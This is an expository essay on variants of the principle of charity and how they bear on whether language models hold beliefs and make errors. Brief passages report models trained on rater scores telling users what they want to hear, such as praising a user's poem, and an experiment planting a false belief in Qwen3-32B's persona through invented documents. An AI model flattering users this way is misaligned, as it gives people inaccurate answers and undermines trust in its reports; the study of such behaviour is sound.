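# Variants of the principle of charity and what they say about language models' beliefs and errors

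## Interpreting a speaker from scratch, and why charity is needed

A principle of charity is a rule for interpreting speakers. When a speaker's words and behaviour fit many accounts of what the speaker believes, the interpreter should prefer accounts on which the speaker makes good sense. Neil Wilson and W. V. Quine gave the first versions in the middle of the twentieth century, and the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) later built a theory of meaning and mind around the idea. Philosophers still disagree about whether making good sense means being right, being consistent, or making only mistakes that other people can understand.

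The disagreement now also applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots. These programs write fluent English, much of it true, but occasionally they state something false with no sign of doubt. When a person does that, listeners can usually tell whether it is a mistake, a joke or a lie, but it is unclear whether a model has any beliefs that could be mistaken. The versions of charity imply different answers, for reasons that go back to a problem in interpreting human speakers.

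### One utterance, two unknowns

In a 1973 article, Davidson describes a man named Kurt who utters "Es regnet". Anyone who knows a little German will report that Kurt has said it is raining. Davidson asked what evidence could support that report for an interpreter who knows no German and has never met Kurt. He used the term "radical interpretation" for working out what a speaker believes and means with no prior knowledge of either.

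An interpreter starting from scratch has little evidence. The philosopher Alex Byrne gives an example in *Interpretivism*: "system K produced the inscription 'es regnet' in circumstances of precipitation". Davidson also allowed his interpreter to tell that Kurt holds the sentence true, meaning that he accepts it as true, before she knows what it means. A traveller, for example, can often see that a stranger is sincerely asserting something without knowing what it is.

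Kirk Ludwig explains in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* that whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on both what he takes it to mean and what he believes. Kurt, for example, holds "Es regnet" true because he takes it to mean that it is raining and believes that it is raining. If the interpreter knew either the meaning or the belief, she could infer the other, but she starts with neither. She can therefore assign the sentence any meaning, provided she also adjusts the belief she attributes to Kurt.

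Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" in a downpour. His words might mean that it is raining, which he believes. They might mean that the harvest will be good, which he believes because he thinks rain is good for crops. Or they might mean that the sun is shining, which he believes despite the downpour. The harvest reading becomes less plausible each time Kurt says the same thing on a wet day in November. But further observation doesn't count against the sunshine reading if an interpreter is willing to credit Kurt with a false belief about the sun every time it rains.

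The structure of language rules out some wrong interpretations. An interpreter has to derive the meanings of whole sentences from the meanings of their words, so a wrong guess about one word can make her misread many sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the case of an interpreter who takes the German "Schnee" to mean grass. She must then explain why German speakers point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee!" She can still do so by attributing enough false beliefs to them about what they are pointing at. The principle of charity is needed to limit the false beliefs she can attribute.

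*One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* describes the original method as holding belief constant and solving for meaning. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about the weather in front of him. She notes that he holds "Es regnet" true when it rains nearby and otherwise does not, and she tentatively concludes that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes the long adjustment that follows. The provisional meanings reveal further beliefs, some of which look odd, and the interpreter revises the meanings or the beliefs until the overall interpretation is stable. On Davidson's account, Kurt can still be wrong on a particular afternoon, when a neighbour's sprinkler is wetting his window, but he cannot be wrong about nearly everything.

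### Davidson's evidence and Lewis's

A year after Davidson's article, David Lewis restated the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), giving the interpreter far more evidence. Lewis's interpreter has every physical fact about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of each part of his body, his physical history, and what depends causally on what. The interpreter must then "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his sentences. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour and its surroundings, without examining the speaker's brain.

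Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts about Karl fix the facts about what he believes and means. He is not proposing a method for finding this out, since nobody could gather that much information. His answer is that the physical facts fix Karl's beliefs and meanings through six constraints. One is charity, and another requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does.

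Lewis also thought that Davidson's method relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, from his life history and all his behaviour, treating speech as just more behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean. They also disagreed about how definite the result would be. Davidson expected several complete interpretations to do equally well, and compared them to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures. Lewis conceded that imperfect solutions might tie, and that there might be more than one way to divide a sentence into meaningful parts. But if anyone proved that two solutions could differ in more than how they divide sentences and still fit every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that a constraint was missing.

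No one has complete knowledge of Karl, but researchers can come close to it with an AI system, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. They can inspect a neural network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), along with its structure, inputs, outputs and history. Chalmers treats getting from these computational facts to beliefs and goals as a third project beside Davidson's and Lewis's. An interpreter of a language model therefore has a practical choice between using only what the model writes and looking inside it as well.

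Lewis's complaint about speech also applies to language models, and is a bigger problem there. A chatbot that only answers questions does almost nothing except produce sentences, so a method that starts from behaviour other than speech has very little evidence to use. There is more evidence when a model runs code or operates a web browser.

### Two jobs for charity

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Byrne, who calls it "interpretivism", says that on this view someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to them. The interpreter's information must exclude the subject's beliefs, or the claim would be empty. Byrne finds the view in Davidson and Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, a system really believes something when the interpretation that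 best predicts its behaviour includes that belief. One of his early examples was a chess computer, whose moves people predict most easily by treating it as an intelligent opponent. Byrne does not count Lewis among the interpretationists, because Lewis asks how some facts determine others, and his answer does not need an interpreter.

One objection is that the right behaviour could have the wrong source. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars that consults a vast list of what a typical person would do given any past history and present stimulation. Peacocke concludes that the body has no beliefs, however normal it seems. Byrne is unconvinced. He thinks that shrinking the computer and putting it inside the skull should make no difference to the verdict, yet the body would then no longer look much like a puppet. He adds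 that an interpretationist who thinks some inner facts do rule out belief can include those facts in the interpreter's information. This matters for language models because their insides are so unlike a brain.

Charity can be a rule of thumb for finding out what people believe. Most people are right about whether it is raining, so an interpreter can reasonably assume that Kurt is too. This rule rests on experience with people, and experience could overturn it. Charity can also be part of what it is to have beliefs, so that nothing counts as a set of beliefs unless it makes good sense by the relevant standard. Davidson held this second, stronger view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed an interpreter to withdraw any particular attribution that charity had suggested, but not to abandon the principle itself, because all interpretation presupposes it.

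Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, in *Davidson*, say the stronger view depends on whether the radical interpreter's standpoint is basic to the concepts of belief and meaning. If it is, whatever she has to assume about speakers is part of being a speaker. If it is only one standpoint among others, her assumptions may reflect only the limits of her evidence.

Davidson's argument for the first option was that language exists for communication, so public evidence must be enough to reveal what a speaker means. In his own chapter, Ludwig objects that communication requires only that people with similar languages and similar, mostly true beliefs can interpret one another, but Davidson needs any possible speaker to be able to interpret any other correctly, in any circumstances. Ludwig thinks people could still understand each other if public evidence were not enough, because they could rely on what they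 know of human psychology and on the fact that other people have bodies and surroundings like their own.

That support is missing for a language model, which has no human body and did not learn its words among the objects they name, so charity's good record with people is weak evidence about what a model believes. Using charity as a rule of thumb for discovering beliefs also assumes that there are beliefs to discover. Lewis separates the common-sense theory of persons' definition of belief from its empirical claim that, for nearly every human being, some set of beliefs and desires fits the definition. He remarks that Karl might have none. The empirical claim is so secure for humans that people don't bother to state it, but it is in dispute for language models.

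Only charity's second role speaks to that dispute. If having beliefs consists in making good sense by the right standard, then a model that meets the standard has beliefs and a model that falls well short of it has none. A great deal then hangs on which standard is the right one, and there are three main candidates:

- The agreement variant prefers the interpretation that makes the most of what the speaker holds true come out true by the interpreter's lights.
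- The coherence variant prefers the interpretation on which the speaker's beliefs are most consistent with one another and best support one another.
- The principle of humanity, Richard Grandy's proposal of 1973, prefers the interpretation that relates beliefs, desires and world as ours are related, so that the speaker's errors are ones we can explain.

Davidson's position shifted among them. He often wrote of agreement, but later divided charity into two principles, one about coherence and one about how beliefs match the world. Lepore and Ludwig see his statement of the second principle as a step towards Grandy. There may be no single right standard. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, argues that people follow many different norms when they attribute beliefs, and that interpretationists must either stop treating belief as a matter of norms or accept a list of norms that varies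 with context.

### A speaker that already writes English

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. Its developers train it on a large amount of writing, adjusting its weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model with only this training is called a base model. If it is given the first page of an astronomy textbook, it continues the textbook, and if the page comes from a pamphlet arguing that the Earth is flat, it will probably continue the pamphlet. Both continuations are good predictions, but an interpreter who took both as sincere would have to conclude that the model changes its mind about the shape of the Earth depending on the text it is given.

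A post-trained model is a base model that its developers have trained further to answer helpfully and truthfully. They typically train it on examples of good answers, then let it generate its own and reinforce those that score well with human judges or automatic checks. Commercial chatbots are post-trained models. They answer fairly consistently about the shape of the Earth when asked in the ordinary way. This makes them look much more like a single speaker with a view than base models do, but it doesn't settle whether they have one.

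Both kinds of model output probabilities for the next token. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. When a user asks for the birth year of an obscure chemist, for example, the model might give 1902 a probability of 0.4 and 1904 a probability of 0.35, with the remainder spread over other years. If the user asks many times, about four in ten answers will be 1902, and each answer may sound equally sure. A developer can also set the software to always take the most likely token. The user then gets 1902 every time, although the model's probabilities haven't changed.

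Kurt's weather reports do not depend on a random draw of this sort, which raises the question of how much an interpreter can learn from a single answer. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, gives up interpreting Karl alone and at one moment. He holds that the correct scheme is the one that does best overall, across times, across circumstances that might have arisen, and across others of Karl's kind. His analogy is a faulty pocket calculator, in which an internal state still counts as storing a certain number because that is what the state does in calculators of that make. An interpreter who applied this approach to a language model would give little weight to one sampled answer and much more to the pattern across many samples and many phrasings of the question.

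A confident falsehood is a false statement that a model makes without hedging, whatever its cause. For interpretation, it is better to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident falsehoods that the model fabricated, as opposed to ones it repeats from its training text or its user, though many writers use the word for all of them. A model that writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon is repeating a popular mistake. If a user asks why a 1991 novel sold so badly but dates it to 1987, and the model accepts the date, it is repeating the user's mistake. An invented birth year for the chemist is a hallucination. Hallucinations have more than one cause, and the definition covers them all. It also leaves open whether the model believes what it writes.

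The definitions assume that a model's words have their ordinary meanings in the language it writes. "The chemist was born in 1902" is false only if the words mean what they mean in English. This assumption is a sensible default because training has fitted the model's use of a word like "rain" to countless sentences in which people used it, and the model's users take the word in the same sense. In this respect, a language model's interpreter is much better off than Kurt's.

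Even the default reading of a speaker's words can turn out to be wrong. Davidson insisted that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). If Kurt had said "It is raining", an English listener would still have needed grounds for taking the words in the usual way, though those grounds would have been easy to find. Lewis also holds that we have to discover whether Karl's language is the same as ours.

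Suppose a model writes that the world has about 0.008 billion people. On the ordinary reading, this means eight million people, when there are really eight thousand million. But suppose the model also writes that light travels about 0.0003 billion metres in a second, and that a billion has twelve zeros. It is then using "billion" in the old British sense of a million million, and all three statements are correct. Reading one word in an unusual sense turns several apparent errors into truths. No similar reinterpretation works for the chemist's birth year. An interpreter could take "1902" to mean 1911, but then everything else the model writes about 1902 would make no sense.

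Charity plays a smaller role in interpreting a language model than in interpreting Kurt, because the ordinary reading of the model's words is often available and the interpreter doesn't have to build a dictionary from nothing. The interpreter still has to decide whether there are beliefs behind the words at all, and when to depart from the ordinary reading. These decisions can interact, because an interpreter determined to find beliefs may be tempted to reinterpret words to get them.

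On the first decision, a variant of charity permits attributing beliefs to a system when some attribution meets that variant's standard well enough. "Well enough" is vague, and probably has to be. Lewis asks only that a person's attitudes conform "more or less" to the principles that define them. Ludwig notes that ordinary usage draws no exact line around the word "agent", and that the less coherence people find in a thing's supposed attitudes, the less sure they are that it is an agent. Because the standards differ, one variant might permit attributing beliefs to a model while another does not. Meeting a variant's standard also doesn't prove that the model has beliefs. An interpretationist who accepts the variant will conclude that it does, but someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can agree that the attribution meets the standard and still deny that the model believes anything.

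## Deciding which of a model's outputs count as held true

All three variants of charity start from a list of sentences that the speaker holds true. Davidson's interpreter gets hers from what Kurt says, assuming that most of his utterances are sincere assertions. Davidson knew that people also lie, joke and tell stories. He thought an interpreter could often detect this, and could still learn from a detected lie what the liar holds true.

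The assumption is harder to maintain for language models. If a user asks a chatbot to play a ship's doctor in 1750, it may write that bad air causes fevers. If a user asks for a summary of a flat-earth pamphlet, it may write several paragraphs of flat-earth claims without repeating that they are the pamphlet's. These cases are easy because an interpreter who reads the request will leave the sentences off her list of those held true. Cases are harder when a model answers yes to one wording of a question and no to another, or gives 1902 as a birth year in one sample and 1904 in the next, because nothing marks either answer as less sincere. Kurt would present the same problem only if he said "Es regnet" and "Es regnet nicht" at random on the same wet afternoon.

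An interpreter of a model has to decide whose statements to collect, how to ask for them, how often to ask, and how much agreement among the answers is enough to count a statement as held true. Different decisions produce different lists of such statements from the same model, even before she applies any variant of charity.

### The network, the conversation or the character

Kurt has one body and, as far as anyone can tell, one set of beliefs. A chatbot's beliefs could belong to the trained network, which uses the same weights for every user, to a single conversation, or to the character that the network plays.

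*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews these candidates. Chalmers, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reject the network because its behaviour varies so much with context that no single set of beliefs and desires predicts it. The ship's doctor and a modern astronomy tutor can run on the same weights, and an interpreter who pools everything they write will find many contradictions.

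Beckmann and Butlin see a stronger case for attributing beliefs to the conversation, meaning the model as it runs one exchange, whichever machines do the computing. If a user mentions a peanut allergy, the model might take it into account ten messages later, but no other conversation contains that information. Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which he thinks is too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network stores intermediate results for every earlier token and draws on them for each new one. In Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, a prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Birch could answer that the same network would recompute all of this from the transcript, so the links add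 no information. An interpretationist doesn't need to settle this dispute, since she only needs to know whether attributing beliefs to the conversation explains what the model writes in it.

A model can play the same character in many conversations. Post-training gives a chatbot a default character, usually a helpful assistant with a name, and some researchers suspect that this assistant is a role like any other. Dung and Thormann (2026) use the example of a model describing its stage fright, which is easy to read as the model playing a person who has it. The model could also be playing a role when it says "The Earth is round."

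*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment suggesting that the network and the character can differ in what they believe. The experiment trained Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on invented documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. Afterwards, the model acted as though it believed the claim when a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) identified it as Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller when the belief would harm the user. Whether an interpreter counted the claim as held true would therefore depend on whether she questioned the model under the name Qwen3.

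According to the computer scientist Bryan Wilder, if the network is a platform that simulates several agents, two characters who contradict each other are no more incoherent than two people who disagree. But if there is a single agent underneath the characters, he says, the contradiction may be a reason to doubt that the agent has beliefs at all.

For studying confident falsehoods, the default assistant in an ordinary conversation is the most useful choice of believer, because that is what people consult. But an interpreter who asks the same question a hundred times normally starts a hundred conversations. If each conversation is a separate believer, she has asked a hundred believers once each, and she can pool their answers only if she treats them as members of one kind, as Lewis did with pocket calculators of the same make.

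### How to ask, and how often

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes three ways to measure a model's confidence in a claim, such as the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is and take the number it gives. She can ask it a hundred times who directed the film and count how often it names Fincher. Or she can ask whether Fincher directed it and look up the probability that the network gives to "True" or "Yes".

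Keeling and Street do not trust the number a model gives for its confidence. That number is one random draw among several the model could have given. Models also learn from human writing how to report confidence, so "75%" may only imitate how people talk about theirs.

Counting answers avoids relying on one draw. If 95 answers in 100 name Fincher, researchers infer a confidence of about 95%, and if 40 name him while the others name Sofia Coppola or Quentin Tarantino, they infer about 40%. But these counts also depend on settings that the user controls. One is the temperature, T, which determines how the network's raw scores for tokens become probabilities. If x_k is the score for token k, its probability is

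p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. With the same weights and the same question, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.60 at a temperature of 2. Users can also restrict sampling to the most likely tokens, which makes any model look more confident. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all the tokens. This removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief.

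The number of samples matters too. If the true rate of "Yes" is 0.7, ten samples will usually contain five to nine "Yes" answers, and a hundred will usually contain about 61 to 79. But taking more samples doesn't correct for the effect of the wording. Keeling and Street point out that models give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", so a hundred samples spread over twenty wordings are better evidence than a hundred samples of one wording.

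An interpreter who rewords a question to test what a model holds true must already know which wordings mean the same thing. Davidson's interpreter, who begins without knowing what any sentence means, could not start with this test. The model's interpreter therefore relies partly on the ordinary meanings of sentences to list those the model holds true, before applying charity.

A model that consistently answers "yes" when asked whether something is true may only have a habit of saying so. Schwitzgebel sets a more demanding test for belief in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. The model should produce a sentence consistently when asked about it directly, and often when it is relevant to something else. It should rarely deny the sentence or say it doesn't know, should draw the obvious conclusions from it, and should keep to it until new evidence appears.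 In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel doubts that a model that answers this way has any belief about the matter, but he thought models were already stable enough on common knowledge, such as the capital of France.

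Wilder and his student Khurram Yamin study models' choices instead of their statements. In their tasks, a model picks from a short list of actions without knowing one relevant fact. If the model has a belief about that fact, the belief should sum up all the information it has about it. Researchers who know the belief should then be unable to predict the model's action any better by also knowing the fact. Strong models come close to meeting this condition. The method also gives the interpreter some of the non-verbal evidence that Lewis wanted, though so far only in simple problems.

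Researchers can also look for beliefs inside the network, but in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) think current methods are too fragile and behaviour should come first.

### Credence from next-token probabilities

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber and the computer scientists Peter Hase, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal have proposed a way to read a model's credence, its degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, directly from the probabilities it computes. Because a model gives probabilities to tokens rather than to whole claims, they use what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is the claim, and measure how much of the probability goes to agreeing.

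They add up the probabilities of every way of assenting, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed", and call the total as(p). The total for every way of dissenting is ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose that, for the claim that the obscure chemist was born in 1902, the model gives 0.38 to "yes", 0.04 to other ways of assenting, 0.15 to "no" and 0.03 to other ways of dissenting. Then as(p) is 0.42, ds(p) is 0.18, and the credence is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.7. The other 0.40 goes to replies that neither assent nor dissent, such as refusals, and the formula ignores them because they may have nothing to do with what the model believes. Hofweber and colleagues think that "yes" and "no" alone may be close enough in practice, which here would give 0.72. They do not require the credences in a claim and its negation to add up to 1, so that a model can have incoherent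 credences.

Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it. Replies such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" neither affirm nor deny a claim, but they still express an attitude towards it. If "yes" counts because of what it means, these replies should count too, but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies because they want to ask whether a model's hedges fit its credence, and they could not do so if the hedges had helped to determine it. That is a good reason to leave out "I am certain that p", but it does not justify leaving out "unsure". Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.10 to "yes", 0.02 to "no" and 0.88 to "unsure". The formula gives it a credence of 0.83, although it would usually answer "unsure".

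The other objection is also about wording. "Is it the case that p?" is only one of many ways to ask, and the others may give different numbers. It also matters whether the question is yes-or-no or open-ended. In the earlier example, the model named 1902 in four out of ten answers when the user asked for the chemist's birth year. The same model could easily have a credence of 0.7 that the chemist was born in 1902 by the Minimal Assent Connection, because agreeing with a suggested year is a different task from producing one.

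Keeling and Street also doubt whether there is anything to measure. They take a credence to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, and they find it plausible but unproven that language models have such states. This doubt is less serious for an interpretationist, who takes a credence to be whatever number best explains the behaviour, whether or not there is a further state behind it. The problem of wording is worse for her, because if the number changes with every rephrasing, no single number explains the behaviour.

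The interpreter needs a threshold above which a sentence counts as held true, whichever measure she uses. Hofweber and colleagues say only that the probability of assent must be "sufficiently high". Schwitzgebel expects no sharp line and recommends attributing a belief when doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

The choice of threshold can decide whether a confident falsehood counts as a false belief. Suppose the model gives the chemist's birth year as 1902 in 40% of its answers and 1904 in 35%. With any threshold above 0.4, the model holds no particular year true, even though it states one without hedging every time. It might still hold true the claim that the chemist was born between 1902 and 1904. With a threshold of 0.3, it holds both years true and contradicts itself. The interpreter should therefore fix the threshold before she checks which sentences are true. If she raises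 it until the falsehoods disappear, she uses charity twice, first to select the sentences the model holds true and then to interpret them.

### Whether a base model's states can be beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues argue that much of this effort is wasted on base models, because a base model's states are not beliefs. A belief is correct when it is true, which is part of what distinguishes believing something from imagining it or wishing for it. On their view, an internal state has that standard of correctness only if its function is to be true. A base model's states instead have the function of predicting text, which they do just as well when the text is false. A base model therefore makes no mistake when it continues a flat-earth pamphlet with more flat-earth claims.

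They think post-training can change this if developers train the model to be truthful. The model's states then acquire a new function and can be beliefs. Training a model from the start on text selected for its truth, or connecting it to the world through a camera, could have the same effect. The argument is narrower than the claim that language models are indifferent to truth, since it allows that many of them are not.

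Its weak point is the contrast between predicting text and being true. A network completing a tide table or a laboratory report will do better if something in it tracks tides or chemicals. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they acquired beliefs because accurate beliefs helped them do that. Training on prediction could likewise produce states whose function is to be true, along with others that track what sort of person wrote the text. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2025) reject several recent arguments that language models cannot have beliefs, and treat the question as an empirical one.

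Keeling and Street cite experiments in which a small separate network was given a language model's activations as the model processed a sentence, and learned to predict better than chance whether the sentence was true. They warn that this doesn't show that the activations are beliefs, since desires that happened to correlate with the truth would allow the same predictions.

If a base model does have beliefs, the flat-earth pamphlet shows only that its output is a poor guide to them. An interpreter who has only the output is then almost as badly off as if the model had no beliefs.

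An interpretationist has a more basic reason to resist the argument, which is that it makes belief depend on causal history. If two developers trained identical models on the same library of accurate books, one choosing it for its accuracy and the other because it was large and cheap, the models would respond identically to everything. But Hofweber and colleagues hold that it matters whether training text is true by design or by accident, so they would have to say that perhaps only the first developer's model has beliefs. Schwitzgebel holds that causal history is generally irrelevant to belief, and an interpretationist has to agree with him here. She may still conclude that a base model has no beliefs, but because its statements change too much from one prompt to another.

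### When training rewards pleasing the rater

Post-training does not reward truth alone, because many of its scores come from human raters. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, remark that training on such scores makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear". Hofweber and colleagues also note that human feedback ties a model to what the rater believes to be true, which may not be close enough to the truth, but they still count models trained on human feedback as trained for truthfulness.

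On their own reasoning, whether a model has beliefs should vary by subject. Raters can check a sum, and a program can check code, so training in those areas rewards correct answers. A rater who can't check an answer, or who is judging praise of his own poem, may reward whatever he likes to hear. The same network could then have beliefs about arithmetic but only a tendency to please when discussing poetry.

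Answers produced to please also affect the list of sentences held true, because the Minimal Assent Connection treats them as sincere assertions when they aren't. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their measure covers only what they call revealed belief, and that it fails for a model that can answer contrary to its beliefs.

An interpreter can partly correct for this by changing who seems to be asking and what answer they seem to want. If the model calls a poem brilliant when told the user wrote it and dull when told the user's rival did, neither verdict should count as held true. The pattern may justify attributing a different belief to the model, though. If its verdict always matches what the user hopes to hear, the simplest explanation may be that it has an accurate belief about the user's hopes.

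### Quasi-belief

Many people will refuse to call any of these states beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see the systems as more human than they are. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, avoids having to settle the matter by introducing the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme of interpretation, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so someone who thinks that belief requires consciousness can agree that a chatbot quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France.

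Chalmers admits that a system needs little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has quasi-beliefs about where the walls are. A quasi-belief can still explain much of what a belief would explain. If a model quasi-believes that a file is in a certain folder and quasi-desires to open the file, other things being equal it will look in that folder.

The software engineer Benjamin Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that quasi-beliefs are too easy to overturn. Telling a model to act as a villain reverses its quasi-beliefs at once, he says, and he thinks a state that one prompt can reverse is better described as a context-dependent prediction. Much of this objection disappears once the interpreter has decided which character's beliefs she wants to identify. The villain is a different character from the assistant, so his lines don't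 count as the assistant's beliefs, just as an actor's lines don't count as the actor's. Congdon's objection is stronger when an irrelevant change in the prompt reverses an answer. Chalmers responds that a model has no quasi-belief on subjects where its answers are that unstable, but that enough of its answers are consistent to support many other quasi-beliefs.

The definition also depends on the phrase "an appropriate scheme of interpretation", and the three variants of charity are rival proposals for what makes a scheme appropriate. Two interpreters who agree on every sentence in the list can therefore still disagree about what the model quasi-believes.

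## Interpreting by maximizing agreement

Once an interpreter has a list of sentences that a speaker holds true, she can apply the agreement variant by counting. For each candidate interpretation, she works out what every sentence on the list would mean and checks whether it would then be true, as far as she can tell. The interpretation's score is the share that come out true:

A(I) = (held-true sentences that are true under interpretation I) / (all held-true sentences)

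She prefers the interpretation with the highest score. Suppose she has heard Kurt say "Es regnet" on twenty occasions. It was raining on nineteen of them. On the other, the sun was out and a sprinkler was wetting his window. If the sentence means that it is raining, Kurt was right nineteen times and the score is 0.95. If it means that the sun is shining, he was right once and the score is 0.05.

### Wilson's Caesar

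The rule began as an answer to the narrower question of how a name comes to stand for a particular person. Griffin's *Charity Begins Much Earlier Than Supposed* traces the term "principle of charity" to Neil Wilson's 1959 article "Substances without Substrata". Wilson imagined a man called Charles who makes five statements about someone he calls Caesar: that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and was married to Boadicea.

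Wilson's rule is to choose the individual who makes the largest number of these statements true. Julius Caesar makes four of the five true, a score of 0.8. Prasutagus, the king of a British tribe, makes only one true, that he was married to Boadicea, so he scores 0.2. By this rule, Charles is talking about Caesar and has a false belief about whom Caesar married. An interpreter who follows a charitable rule can therefore still attribute errors to a speaker, and in this case can also identify which statement is wrong.

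Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, points out that Wilson takes the meanings of the other names for granted. If Charles used "Boadicea" as a name for Calpurnia, Julius Caesar's actual wife, all five statements would be true. An interpreter who starts from scratch must therefore score readings of the whole language at once. With a language model, the interpreter already has the ordinary meanings of the other words, so they can often work as Wilson did, on one doubtful name at a time.

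Counting truths is not enough, because an interpreter could get a perfect score by taking every sentence to mean that 1 = 1, as Båve notes in *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism*. One remedy is to count the sentences a speaker rejects as well. Kurt rejects "Es regnet" on dry days, and if it meant that 1 = 1, he would be rejecting an obvious truth. The interpreter could still get a perfect score by giving accepted sentences one meaning and rejected sentences another, but then she could not derive the meanings of sentences from those of their words.

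### From maximizing to optimizing

Quine cited Wilson's principle with approval in 1960, but he cared more about individual blunders than about how many statements came out true. He warned translators that "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation", so a translator who attributes a startling falsehood to a speaker should first suspect her translation. Quine later shortened this advice to "Save the obvious", where "obvious" meant what nearly everyone in a community would accept without hesitation. For example, if people standing in the rain will not assent to a sentence, a translator has reason not to translate it as "It is raining".

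Gibson reads Quine's rule as a filter on one attribution at a time, so it differs greatly from Wilson's count. The rule explains why an interpreter should wonder what a model means by "billion" when it states that the world has 0.008 billion people. But if a model writes that the obscure chemist was born in 1902 when he was born in 1911, the statement is false without being startling, and the rule gives the interpreter no reason to look for another reading.

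In his 1973 article, Davidson applied charity to a speaker's whole language and recommended making speakers "right, so far as we can tell, as often as possible". He knew this could not be taken literally, because a language has infinitely many sentences and so there is no total to maximize. Gibson suggests Davidson might have accepted a proportion in a large, representative sample.

Davidson also thought some mistakes should count less than others, and he later spoke of optimizing agreement instead of maximizing it. If Kurt says "Es regnet" because a sprinkler has fooled him, his mistake counts little against an interpretation, since anyone could make it. It counts much more if he says it while looking up at a cloudless sky. In the same year, Grandy used an example about a martini to make explicable error central to his own principle.

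Davidson did not specify how much less explicable errors should count against an interpretation, so an interpreter has to judge for herself how easy each mistake is to make. The less she counts explicable errors, the closer her method comes to the principle of humanity. Counting them almost as much as other errors helps show what agreement contributes by itself.

### Why a speaker must be right about something

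Davidson argued that if we cannot interpret a creature as having beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our standards, we have no reason to think that it has beliefs or is saying anything. In his view, charity therefore does not rest on a generous view of human intelligence.

The argument works well for a machine that prints grammatical English sentences at random. It might print "Lima is in Peru" and then "Snow is hot", and nothing about Peru or snow would have affected either sentence. Changing the dictionary would not help, because the machine's output has no pattern for a better one to capture. A new dictionary can help when a speaker is wrong in a regular way. If Kurt said "Es regnet" whenever it was dry, the interpreter would take the sentence to mean that it is dry, and would no longer count him as wrong.

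But the argument shows only that a speaker must tend to be right, not that she must be right most of the time. Davidson needed it to support "massive agreement". A village weather prophet might be right about tomorrow's rain on 60% of days, where guessing would give 50%. Her predictions would then have some connection with the weather, and her neighbours would have reason to interpret her. They would have less reason, but still some, if she were right on 55% of days.

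Davidson's other argument is that a false belief has to be about something, and that only true beliefs can determine what it is about. In "Thought and Talk" (1975), he asked how sure we can be that some ancient people believed the Earth was flat. The Earth is a large, cool, solid body that circles a hot star. He asked whether we can be certain that someone who believes none of this is thinking about the Earth at all.

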